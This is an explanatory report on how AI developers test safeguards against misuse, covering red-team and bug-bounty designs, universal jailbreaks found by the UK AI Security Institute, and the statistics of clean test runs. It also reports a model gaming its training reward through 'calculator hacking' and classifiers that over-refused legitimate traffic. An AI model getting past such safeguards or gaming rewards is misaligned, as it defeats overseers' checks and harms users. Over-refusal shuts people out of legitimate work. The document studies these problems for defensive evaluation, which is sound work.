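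In a side experiment, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 3 models to be more compliant. The models then refused far less often but kept their accuracy on the chemistry test, so the original training had left the knowledge in place and only made the models less likely to share it.

The researchers found that few companies reported both measurements at the time. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported on versions it called "low-refusal", without defining the term, and Google reported only on the protected Gemini 1.5. Outside testers such as METR and the AI Security Institute mostly examined protected models, possibly because companies gave them nothing else.

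### What the companies count as enough

Once a developer has both measurements, it must decide whether the safeguards are good enough given the model's dangerous capabilities. The companies' published standards leave much of that decision to judgment.

| Document | Where the standard applies | Operative words | What the company considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before release of a model at the "High" threshold | Risks are "sufficiently minimized" | The likelihood of severe harm in use, with the safeguards taken into account |
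| OpenAI, May 2026 | Before release of any model that the framework covers | Risks "remain within acceptable levels" | The scale and probability of harm, the safeguards and "appropriate safety margins" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Recommended to all leading developers whose models could help people make known chemical or biological weapons | A "strong argument" that small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" | How hard it is to jailbreak the model reliably, and precautions against opportunistic theft |
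| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before external release of a model at one of its misuse thresholds | The added likelihood of harm has been "reduced to an acceptable level" | How well the safeguards work, the size of the release, other available models and past incidents |

OpenAI's 2026 framework, Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's framework do not set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. OpenAI gives numbers for deaths and damage, but only to define the harm.

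OpenAI's older policy still matters because it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks, as OpenAI (2026) said when the newer document appeared. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI wants, and concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

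The 2025 policy had no safeguard standard for models at the "Critical" threshold, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra, and that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards so that they would be "appropriate" for releasing such capabilities. A reader can't tell from the word "appropriate" what test result would have been inadequate.

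Anthropic is more specific about whom the safeguards must stop, but it says this in a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it already has, including classifiers no weaker than its first set. It expects to meet the recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee that it will. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy required safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put them in place.

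The policy does contain one goal that someone could check. By the time its models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants its internal red team to be better at finding possible jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Meeting that goal would show that Anthropic had good testers, but not how much risk remained after their testing.

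Google DeepMind also allows a company to compare its model with those of its rivals. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if an equally capable public model already has few safeguards. Even if so, this doesn't show that the new model is safe, and the same safeguards could go from inadequate to adequate because a competitor released a model with few of its own. Anthropic allows such comparisons too, but promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

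The companies have a reason for avoiding numbers. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail in advance which tests will matter or which safeguards will be needed, and Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. A probability that nobody knows how to estimate would add little. But a company could still commit to something that others can observe, such as the kind of red-team result that would make it delay a release.

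### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from lacking practices that at least one competitor had already adopted in writing.

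No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues object to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" when no measurable condition defines them. They argue that without an explicit limit, a company in effect decides what risk is acceptable by choosing its safeguards, and outsiders have trouble noticing if the limit changes. They would accept a limit stated in words if someone could check whether the company had met it.

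They prefer to pair two conditions, so that if a model reaches a certain level on a measure of risk, its safeguards must reach a certain level on a separate measure. For misuse, developers would normally measure the risk by testing the model without safeguards, and the safeguards by testing the model with them in place. Many companies had not clearly written down even the first condition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies from the same period and found that all twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine had capability thresholds.

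The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy could score lower than a careless one with a detailed policy. They also depend on the scorers' judgment and on a benchmark that one of the scorers, Siméon Campos, helped develop.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that METR compared, and the scores predate the new ones. The criticism of undefined limits still applies to Google DeepMind, whose 2026 framework keeps the phrase "acceptable level". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an overall improvement that still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. It suggests that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems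 are safe, and whether their arguments are adequate.

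## Testing safeguards against people who want to misuse the model

However a developer defines its limit on acceptable risk, someone has to attack the safeguards to find out whether they keep the model within that limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives a detailed plan for doing this. It describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, with a novice defined as someone who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The company wants to know how many hours a novice would need to get past the safeguards, and how much help they would get from the assistant by doing so.

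### Choosing the requests

Experts on the harm in question start by writing a set of requests that covers what an attacker would need from the model on the way to causing that harm. The choice of requests greatly affects the result. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of Anthropic's classifiers in which outsiders tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 of their reports included a successful answer to the easiest question, but only four included one to the hardest. If Anthropic had used only questions like the hardest one, the same safeguards would have looked much stronger. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

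But the answers to such questions may be dangerous to keep, so developers often use safer stand-ins, as Anthropic did with its ten questions. Testers may already know the answers to stand-ins or be able to look them up, which lets them notice mistakes by the model that a novice would usually miss.

A representative set is also hard to write when many routes lead to the same harm, as in cybersecurity. Clymer and colleagues suggest using tasks that are especially easy, or especially close to legitimate work, a shortcut like the one in the inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer still has to show, with evidence or expert judgment, that an attacker who can't get help with those tasks won't get help with the rest.

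### Choosing and equipping the red team

The red team has to be at least as able, well equipped and motivated as the attackers in the developer's claim. In the plan, it consists of contractors and members of the public. The developer hires the contractors for their record of getting past safeguards, and pays them a wage plus a bonus that grows with the amount of help they extract from the model. Members of the public join through a bug bounty, which pays only for success. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others, partly to stop people from getting bored and making less effort.

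Testers know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. They can use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and can look for jailbreaks that other people have published or are selling. They can also word the requests however they like and start with the easiest, whereas a real attacker would need particular answers in a particular order. This makes the test somewhat harder on the safeguards than real use would be, so it errs on the side of caution.

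All of this testing is designed around novices, so the developer can't reuse the result for a claim about misuse by states. The timing of the testing also has to fit the claim. Clymer and colleagues let the red team search for months and keep it working after release.

### Grading the answers and recording the effort

Testers then need a way to decide whether an answer would have helped. In the plan, graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would have given without safeguards).

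In Anthropic's version of this, a model without safeguards first answers each question. An AI model then lists the key information in those answers, and an AI grader checks how much of the list appears in the answer the tester obtained. Anthropic counted an attack on a question as successful if the tester's answer scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards.

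The comparison is necessary because getting past safeguards can make a model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right, but only 49% under one method of attack and 32.3% under another. A reply can therefore look like a complete failure of the safeguards but be full of mistakes. The gap between the two attacks also worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

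The rules for submitting answers also affect the result. The most realistic option is to keep the correct answer from testers and penalise them for each wrong submission, since a novice who followed bad instructions would lose time. The strictest is to tell testers the correct answer in advance, so they know when to push the model further. Clymer and colleagues choose a middle course, where testers don't know the answer but can submit once every five minutes without penalty.

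The output is a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of work. If a tester fulfils twelve requests in 40 hours, the curve shows whether each one took new effort or they found a single method in hour 39 and used it on all twelve, which is far more worrying.

### What each measure can support

Developers and outside testers report their results in several ways, which support different conclusions.

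| Measure | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on a fixed set of requests | A cheap, repeatable comparison between two versions, or a check that an old weakness has not returned | A claim about people who change their approach after each refusal |
| Share of requests that the red team fulfilled | An estimate of how much help attackers of that skill could get in that time | A claim about attackers with more time, or about requests outside the set |
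| Hours to a universal jailbreak | An estimate of how much skilled work it takes to defeat the safeguards across a whole field | A claim about people who copy the method once someone has found it |
| Serious weaknesses per thousand attempts | A comparison between systems that received different amounts of attack | A firm ranking when testers found only a few weaknesses |

A test of safeguards should also measure how many attacks fail without them. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the testers' attempts against several versions of the model. Only about 16% worked on the version with no safeguards, probably because testers had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Refusal training lowered the figure to about 14%, a classifier on users' messages lowered it to 2%, and a second classifier on the model's replies lowered it to 0.5%. If Anthropic had reported only that 99.5%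 of these attacks failed against its safeguards, it would have overstated their effect, because about 84% failed without any.

An average also hides whether the successful attacks were scattered or all came from one universal jailbreak.

### Testing account bans separately

The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. For example, if the developer keeps banning a red team's accounts, the team spends its time opening new ones, and the developer learns little about the classifiers.

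In the plan by Clymer and colleagues, the main red team therefore keeps its accounts. The system tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to avoid suspicion. A second team works only on getting past the identity checks and measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. Experts adjust its result for illegal methods that testers can't try. The developer then combines the two:

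> total time = time spent attacking + (number of bans × time to replace an account)

As an invented example, suppose the tester with twelve requests in 40 hours would have lost her account five times, and the second team needs six hours on average to replace one. Adding the replacement time, the developer would record 70 hours for those twelve requests. This calculation counts a ban only as a delay. Some attackers would give up after the first ban or attract police attention, while others might have the money to replace an account much faster than the testers did.

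The test also has to account for repairs to the safeguards. A tester who finds a jailbreak can use it on every request in the set that afternoon, but a real attacker who needs only a few answers a day may have used it just a few times before the developer fixes it the next morning. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer update its safeguards during the test every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. They assume a novice could use at most three answers a day. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give altered copies of each one to several testers to get a more stable estimate of how well the repairs work.

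A developer has to attack safeguards in combination as well as separately, because an attack that beats one may be more likely to beat another. If so, multiplying two safeguards' failure rates would underestimate how often attacks beat both. Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of detectors on the same set of attacks. Pairing a separate classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity, worked better than pairing it with a second separate classifier. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

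### Anthropic's first classifier test

In the test that Sharma and colleagues describe, Anthropic protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers. One checked users' messages, and the other checked the model's reply as it appeared and could stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that AI models generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and allow.

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic told testers how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the report answered. For most of the programme, testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. Anthropic estimates from usage logs that testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence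 interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail the unprotected model gave, though nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no tester got answers to more than six across all their reports.

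One report at first seemed to answer every question. Anthropic traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the reply. Excluding this report makes sense in a study of classifiers, but a requirement that covers the whole system should count it, because an attacker could benefit from a failure in any part.

The most successful testers mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Many of their answers scored much higher than their usefulness justified, which is evidence in the safeguards' favour. But exploiting the grading also took up some of the 4,720 hours, so the testers spent less time than that attacking the classifiers.

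The larger problem was that the classifiers in this test would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Anthropic then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, no bounty hunters had attacked that version, so the evidence from people who adapt their attacks covered only the earlier version, which refused too much to be sold.

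### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, report on attacks against versions that were fit for use. Testers now tried to get the model to answer eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got it to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail the unprotected model gave.

The first system in the table uses the earlier two-classifier design, set to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The second replaces it with one classifier that reads each reply together with the request. The third uses a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to check whatever looks suspicious. In the production system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier.

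| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for request and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the bounty | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None | 0.050% |

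In the 2025 test, the design withstood thousands of hours of attack while refusing nearly half of all traffic. After Anthropic adjusted it for customers, testers found four universal jailbreaks in this last-generation version. They reported needing 27 hours on average to find them. The two tests used different models and numbers of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason to distrust any robustness figure reported without a refusal rate.

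The improvement from the first system to the last is probably real, though the numbers are small. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and would have found one or none about one time in nine by chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a single tester may make thousands while pursuing one idea. Anthropic also changed the questions and the structure of the bounty for the two-stage system.

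The time testers needed to find attacks ranks the systems less clearly. The one universal jailbreak against the single-classifier system took 100 hours to find. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the only one found in the production system took 30 hours, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. These times aren't directly comparable, because some are for attacks that got the model to answer every question and others for attacks that got it to answer most.

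Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 attempts. Their similar failure against the production system is therefore weak evidence that such experts would fail too.

### How long experts need

Government testers have had more success than the bounty hunters. The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These attacks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

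However, the report found that protections against biological misuse took roughly 40 times as much effort to break in the newer of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the older system's protections, using a weakness that was already public. The newer system's protections took more than seven hours and a new method to break. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop such an attack.

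Getting past the second system's safeguards for the first time took seven hours, but a novice might not have to repeat that work. If the method becomes public, the novice could use it until the developer fixes the weakness.

The seven-hour figure doesn't apply to all models. The Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The time can also depend on the kind of misuse, so a figure in hours means very little unless the reader knows which kind it applies to. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request.

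In a public attack competition, differences in the models' general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well their safeguards held up. The Institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences. It also cautions that a model's willingness to answer does not measure risk.

### Tests of the newest models

The pattern continued in 2026 with cyberattacks, which most of the earlier safeguards had not been built to stop. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, and it also worked when the model was carrying out tasks over many steps. Because OpenAI supplied the requests, the Institute measured the safeguards against the company's own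 view of what they should block.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This is a large improvement if the tests are fair. The figure seems to describe only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, so the full system may do better. The refusal rate doesn't show whether the 8.5% of requests that the model failed to refuse were isolated failures or came from one jailbreak method that works reliably.

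OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes other tests of Astra. The company retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, attacked the model with its latest automated red-teaming systems, and had people inside and outside the company look for new jailbreaks. The overview concludes that Astra is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. It refers readers to a longer system card and does not itself say how many hours testers spent, how many universal jailbreaks they found or how skilled they were. A reader would need this information to compare Astra with the systems in Anthropic's table.

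### Counting wrongful refusals

Anthropic's 44% refusal rate shows how much a safeguard can hinder legitimate users. A developer can usually make a classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks a message, which improves the result against the red team but also blocks more legitimate messages.

Developers can estimate how often the safeguards would refuse harmless requests by testing them on real traffic. Anthropic did this for its production system in December 2025, using a "shadow deployment" in which the classifiers assess live traffic without interfering. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests may have been dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

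That is negligible for most customers, but it may not be for a working chemist or virologist. An average over all traffic includes vast numbers of requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets, so the rate for scientists could be higher. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. In the later study, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A developer should therefore report refusals for the professions most likely to run into the safeguards, as well as for all users.

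*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, starts from the premise that developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends that companies publish wrongful-refusal rates next to their results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk, and give separate results for each major way of offering a model. OpenAI already makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk, so a single figure for "Astra" would combine at least two levels of protection.

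### How a good result can mislead

A fixed set of test questions can miss whole areas where safeguards are weak. The UK AI Security Institute found that protection varied even within a single field, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A developer whose questions all came from the well-protected part of a field would miss these weaknesses. Similarly, testing with old jailbreaks can show only that the developer has fixed the problems it knew about.

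Safeguards can also become tuned to the people who test them. If a developer trains its classifiers on the red team's attacks and then invites the same people back, the new test will partly measure how well the classifiers have fit those testers' methods. Clymer and colleagues allow training on the red team's attacks only through the routine repairs that would also happen after release. When Anthropic compared its detectors in 2026, it used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had never gone into training. However, it chose the weighting between paired detectors on that same test data, which can make results look better than they are. For the probe and the small classifier, equal weights did almost as well.

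Giving testers too little time may be the easiest mistake to make, since testing delays a release. The universal jailbreak that took 100 hours would not have appeared in a test that gave each person two working weeks, or about 80 hours. A developer that stopped there would have truthfully reported that nobody had found one. The curves in the plan by Clymer and colleagues help show whether testers were still making progress when the test ended. If they were, the result reflects the length of the test more than the strength of the safeguards.

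Finally, some testers would rather not find a way past the safeguards. An employee who owns shares in the company may gain from a quick release, so Clymer and colleagues would exclude anyone with such a stake from the contracted red team. Bounties give testers a reason to succeed, but only to the level that earns the payout. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers received payouts for answers with half the detail of the unprotected model's, and might have found stronger attacks if the rewards had been larger.

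Government institutes own no shares in the companies whose safeguards they test. OpenAI has had both the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute attack its safeguards against biological misuse, and the UK institute's results suggest that government testers are not lenient. But they test under voluntary agreements, so they still depend on the company for access.

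## How many clean tests a low failure rate requires

Suppose skilled, highly motivated testers attack a model's safeguards 3,000 times and never get past them. The developer can use this result to calculate an upper limit on how often the safeguards fail. That limit is still high for a product that people use millions of times, and it holds only if the tests resemble how people later use the model.

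### The bound after a clean run

Let p be the chance that the safeguards fail in any one trial, and assume that p never changes and that no trial affects another. Each trial then has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, and n trials in a row have a chance of (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely, so statisticians usually reject every value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

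> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than a few dozen trials the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the developer can't rule out one that high, and at that rate a million uses would produce roughly 1,000 failures.

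For catastrophic harm, a developer would rather claim that there will probably be no failure at all. If p is the chance of failure per use, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To keep that below 5%, p has to be below about 0.0513/N. After n clean trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n. Setting the two limits equal gives n ≈ 58N, so the developer needs about 58 clean trials for every future use.

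| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 19.5 million | About 58 million | 5% chance of any |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares these requirements with the tests researchers use. AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures supports an upper bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, on the failure rate. A model that failed one time in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

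Kaur also argues that such tests provide stronger evidence when failures are common. For example, even one failure in 520 prompts favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would have produced about five failures. But nobody would accept either rate for help with a biological weapon.

A developer that reports a failure rate of 0% also has to report how many trials it ran and what it counted as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected results at or near zero from several AI companies. One company had repeated a single task many times, while another counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each. Neither the number of repeats nor the number of tasks can simply be used as n in the formula.

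### Attackers choose their inputs

The failure rate p is an average over the inputs in the test, but attackers look for inputs that cause failures. If the 569,000 bounty attempts on Anthropic's two-stage classifiers were independent trials, the rule of three would put the rate of universal jailbreaks below about 1 in 190,000 attempts. Outside experts still found some, because the calculation is valid only for attempts like those in the bounty.

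Kaur points out that a model's failures may all lie among inputs that the test almost never includes but attackers use almost every time. A test without failures therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless the developer can show that the test inputs are like those the model will receive in use.

If a tester sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one in response to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. By the earlier formula, a developer that expected 100 serious attackers would need about 5,800 test campaigns, all unsuccessful, to show that the chance of any attack succeeding is below 5%.

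One failed campaign can still be much stronger evidence than one failed prompt. Suppose a red team would break weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the safeguards are strong by nine. To know these percentages, the developer has to test the same red team on a reference model that it knows can produce the harm. Kaur says companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Even the strong safeguards in this example would probably fail against a group of 100 attackers, since one attacker in ten can break them.

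### Failures arrive together

Safeguards against jailbreaks may hold for months and then fail every time someone uses a newly published method, rather than failing at a steady rate such as 1 in 1,000. The number of methods tested therefore matters more than the number of prompts. If 3,000 test prompts are variations on 30 jailbreak methods, and each method works on either all its variations or none, the developer has run only 30 trials of whether another method will work. If none of the 30 methods works, the upper bound on the chance that another will work is 9.5%, compared with 0.1% if the 3,000 prompts were independent.

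In less extreme cases, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of prompts in each family of variations, and ρ runs from 0, if results within a family are unrelated, to 1, if they are always the same. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide, but any such clustering makes a clean run more likely to happen by luck.

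### Deployment differs from the test

Developers can reduce the difference between tests and ordinary use by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the new model misbehaves.

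The predictions were good on the whole, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, rather than changes in what users asked.

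A rule-of-three bound could be wrong by a similar factor even without an attacker. Williams and colleagues also set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misaligned behaviour, which is the bound that 100,000 clean conversations would support. A million conversations at that rate would include about 30 failures. The researchers still regard traditional stress tests as crucial for rare and severe failures.

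### What aviation engineers concluded

Software engineers had met these limits by the early 1990s, when they wanted to show that aircraft software would cause less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

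Finding and fixing faults doesn't reduce the testing needed by enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest take longer to appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

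A repair can also introduce a new fault, so clean tests run before it are evidence about the old version. For the same reason, a developer that retrains its safeguard classifiers to stop a jailbreak can't simply add its earlier clean tests to the new total.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a language model in parallel, which makes millions of automated trials possible. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could show a very low failure rate for a system that receives few inputs and can be tested much faster than real time.

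Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheaper computing had made very extensive testing feasible in their field. But with testing on that scale, the main doubts concern the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. An AI developer running millions of trials has to use an automated grader as the oracle. If the grader detects only half of all failures, a clean run of n trials supports an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n.

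### How much depends on prior evidence

The 95% bound does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. To make that kind of statement, one has to begin with some belief about the rate and update it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

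> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another clean period of the same length is therefore only 50%. By this calculation, a 95% chance of N clean uses requires 19N clean trials. That is fewer than 58N, but it still means testing the model far more times than it will be used.

Prior evidence would reduce the amount of testing needed only if it were very strong. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their examples, the observer must have thought the odds were nearly even before the test began, because the 1,000 hours barely change them.

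Littlewood and Strigini then consider where such confidence could come from. One source is the developer's record with similar products. If a method of building software has succeeded in all n projects so far, someone with no other information should give it an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again. After five successes, that still leaves a one-in-seven chance of failure, and the formula applies only if the new project resembles the old ones. Engineers can also combine several independently written programs, but these tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system. They find that combining all this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that a target of one in a billion requires.

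The record for AI safeguards is discouraging, since the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested up to the end of 2025. A developer needs a specific reason to believe its own system is an exception, and a modest number of clean tests doesn't provide one.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting only successes and failures discards information, because a safeguard that almost failed looks the same as one that held easily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to predict how a model will behave when it receives many more queries than testers can send. A model's replies vary, so it may refuse a query once but answer it on the hundredth attempt.

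1. For each test query, estimate its elicitation probability, meaning the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. Testers can sample many replies, or calculate how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the highest scores will lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are.
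3. Fit a line to the ten highest scores.
4. Extend the line. With 1,000 test queries, the riskiest one represents roughly the top 0.1%. The line gives an estimate for the top 0.001%, which is what the model would be likely to face in 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using queries written by an AI model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

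A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean a true rate of 1 in 100. Even so, developers can use the forecasts to anticipate failures that a clean test would miss. The forecasts can also reveal a danger from repeated attempts. Jones and colleagues found that an attacker who keeps trying could be very likely to get a harmful answer, even when no single query works reliably.

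Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful answer, because calculating that takes little compute. A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked them for useful information. In 75% of cases in that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues never forecast across more than a thousandfold increase in queries. They expect the line to continue for billions of queries, but checking that would require running that many.

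In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real chatbot prompts that the data set marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. If a rare kind of prompt is especially dangerous and the test set contains none of it, the line describes only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that better forecasting can't fix this if the common prompts contain little information about the rare ones.

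One proposal is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a password-guarding game and a simple grid game with traps, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk, though neither game closely resembles a determined person's search for a jailbreak.

Other researchers make rare failures more common during testing, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model to find harmful replies, then reweights them to match the original model's probabilities. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 for a given query. Ruling out a failure rate that high by ordinary testing takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

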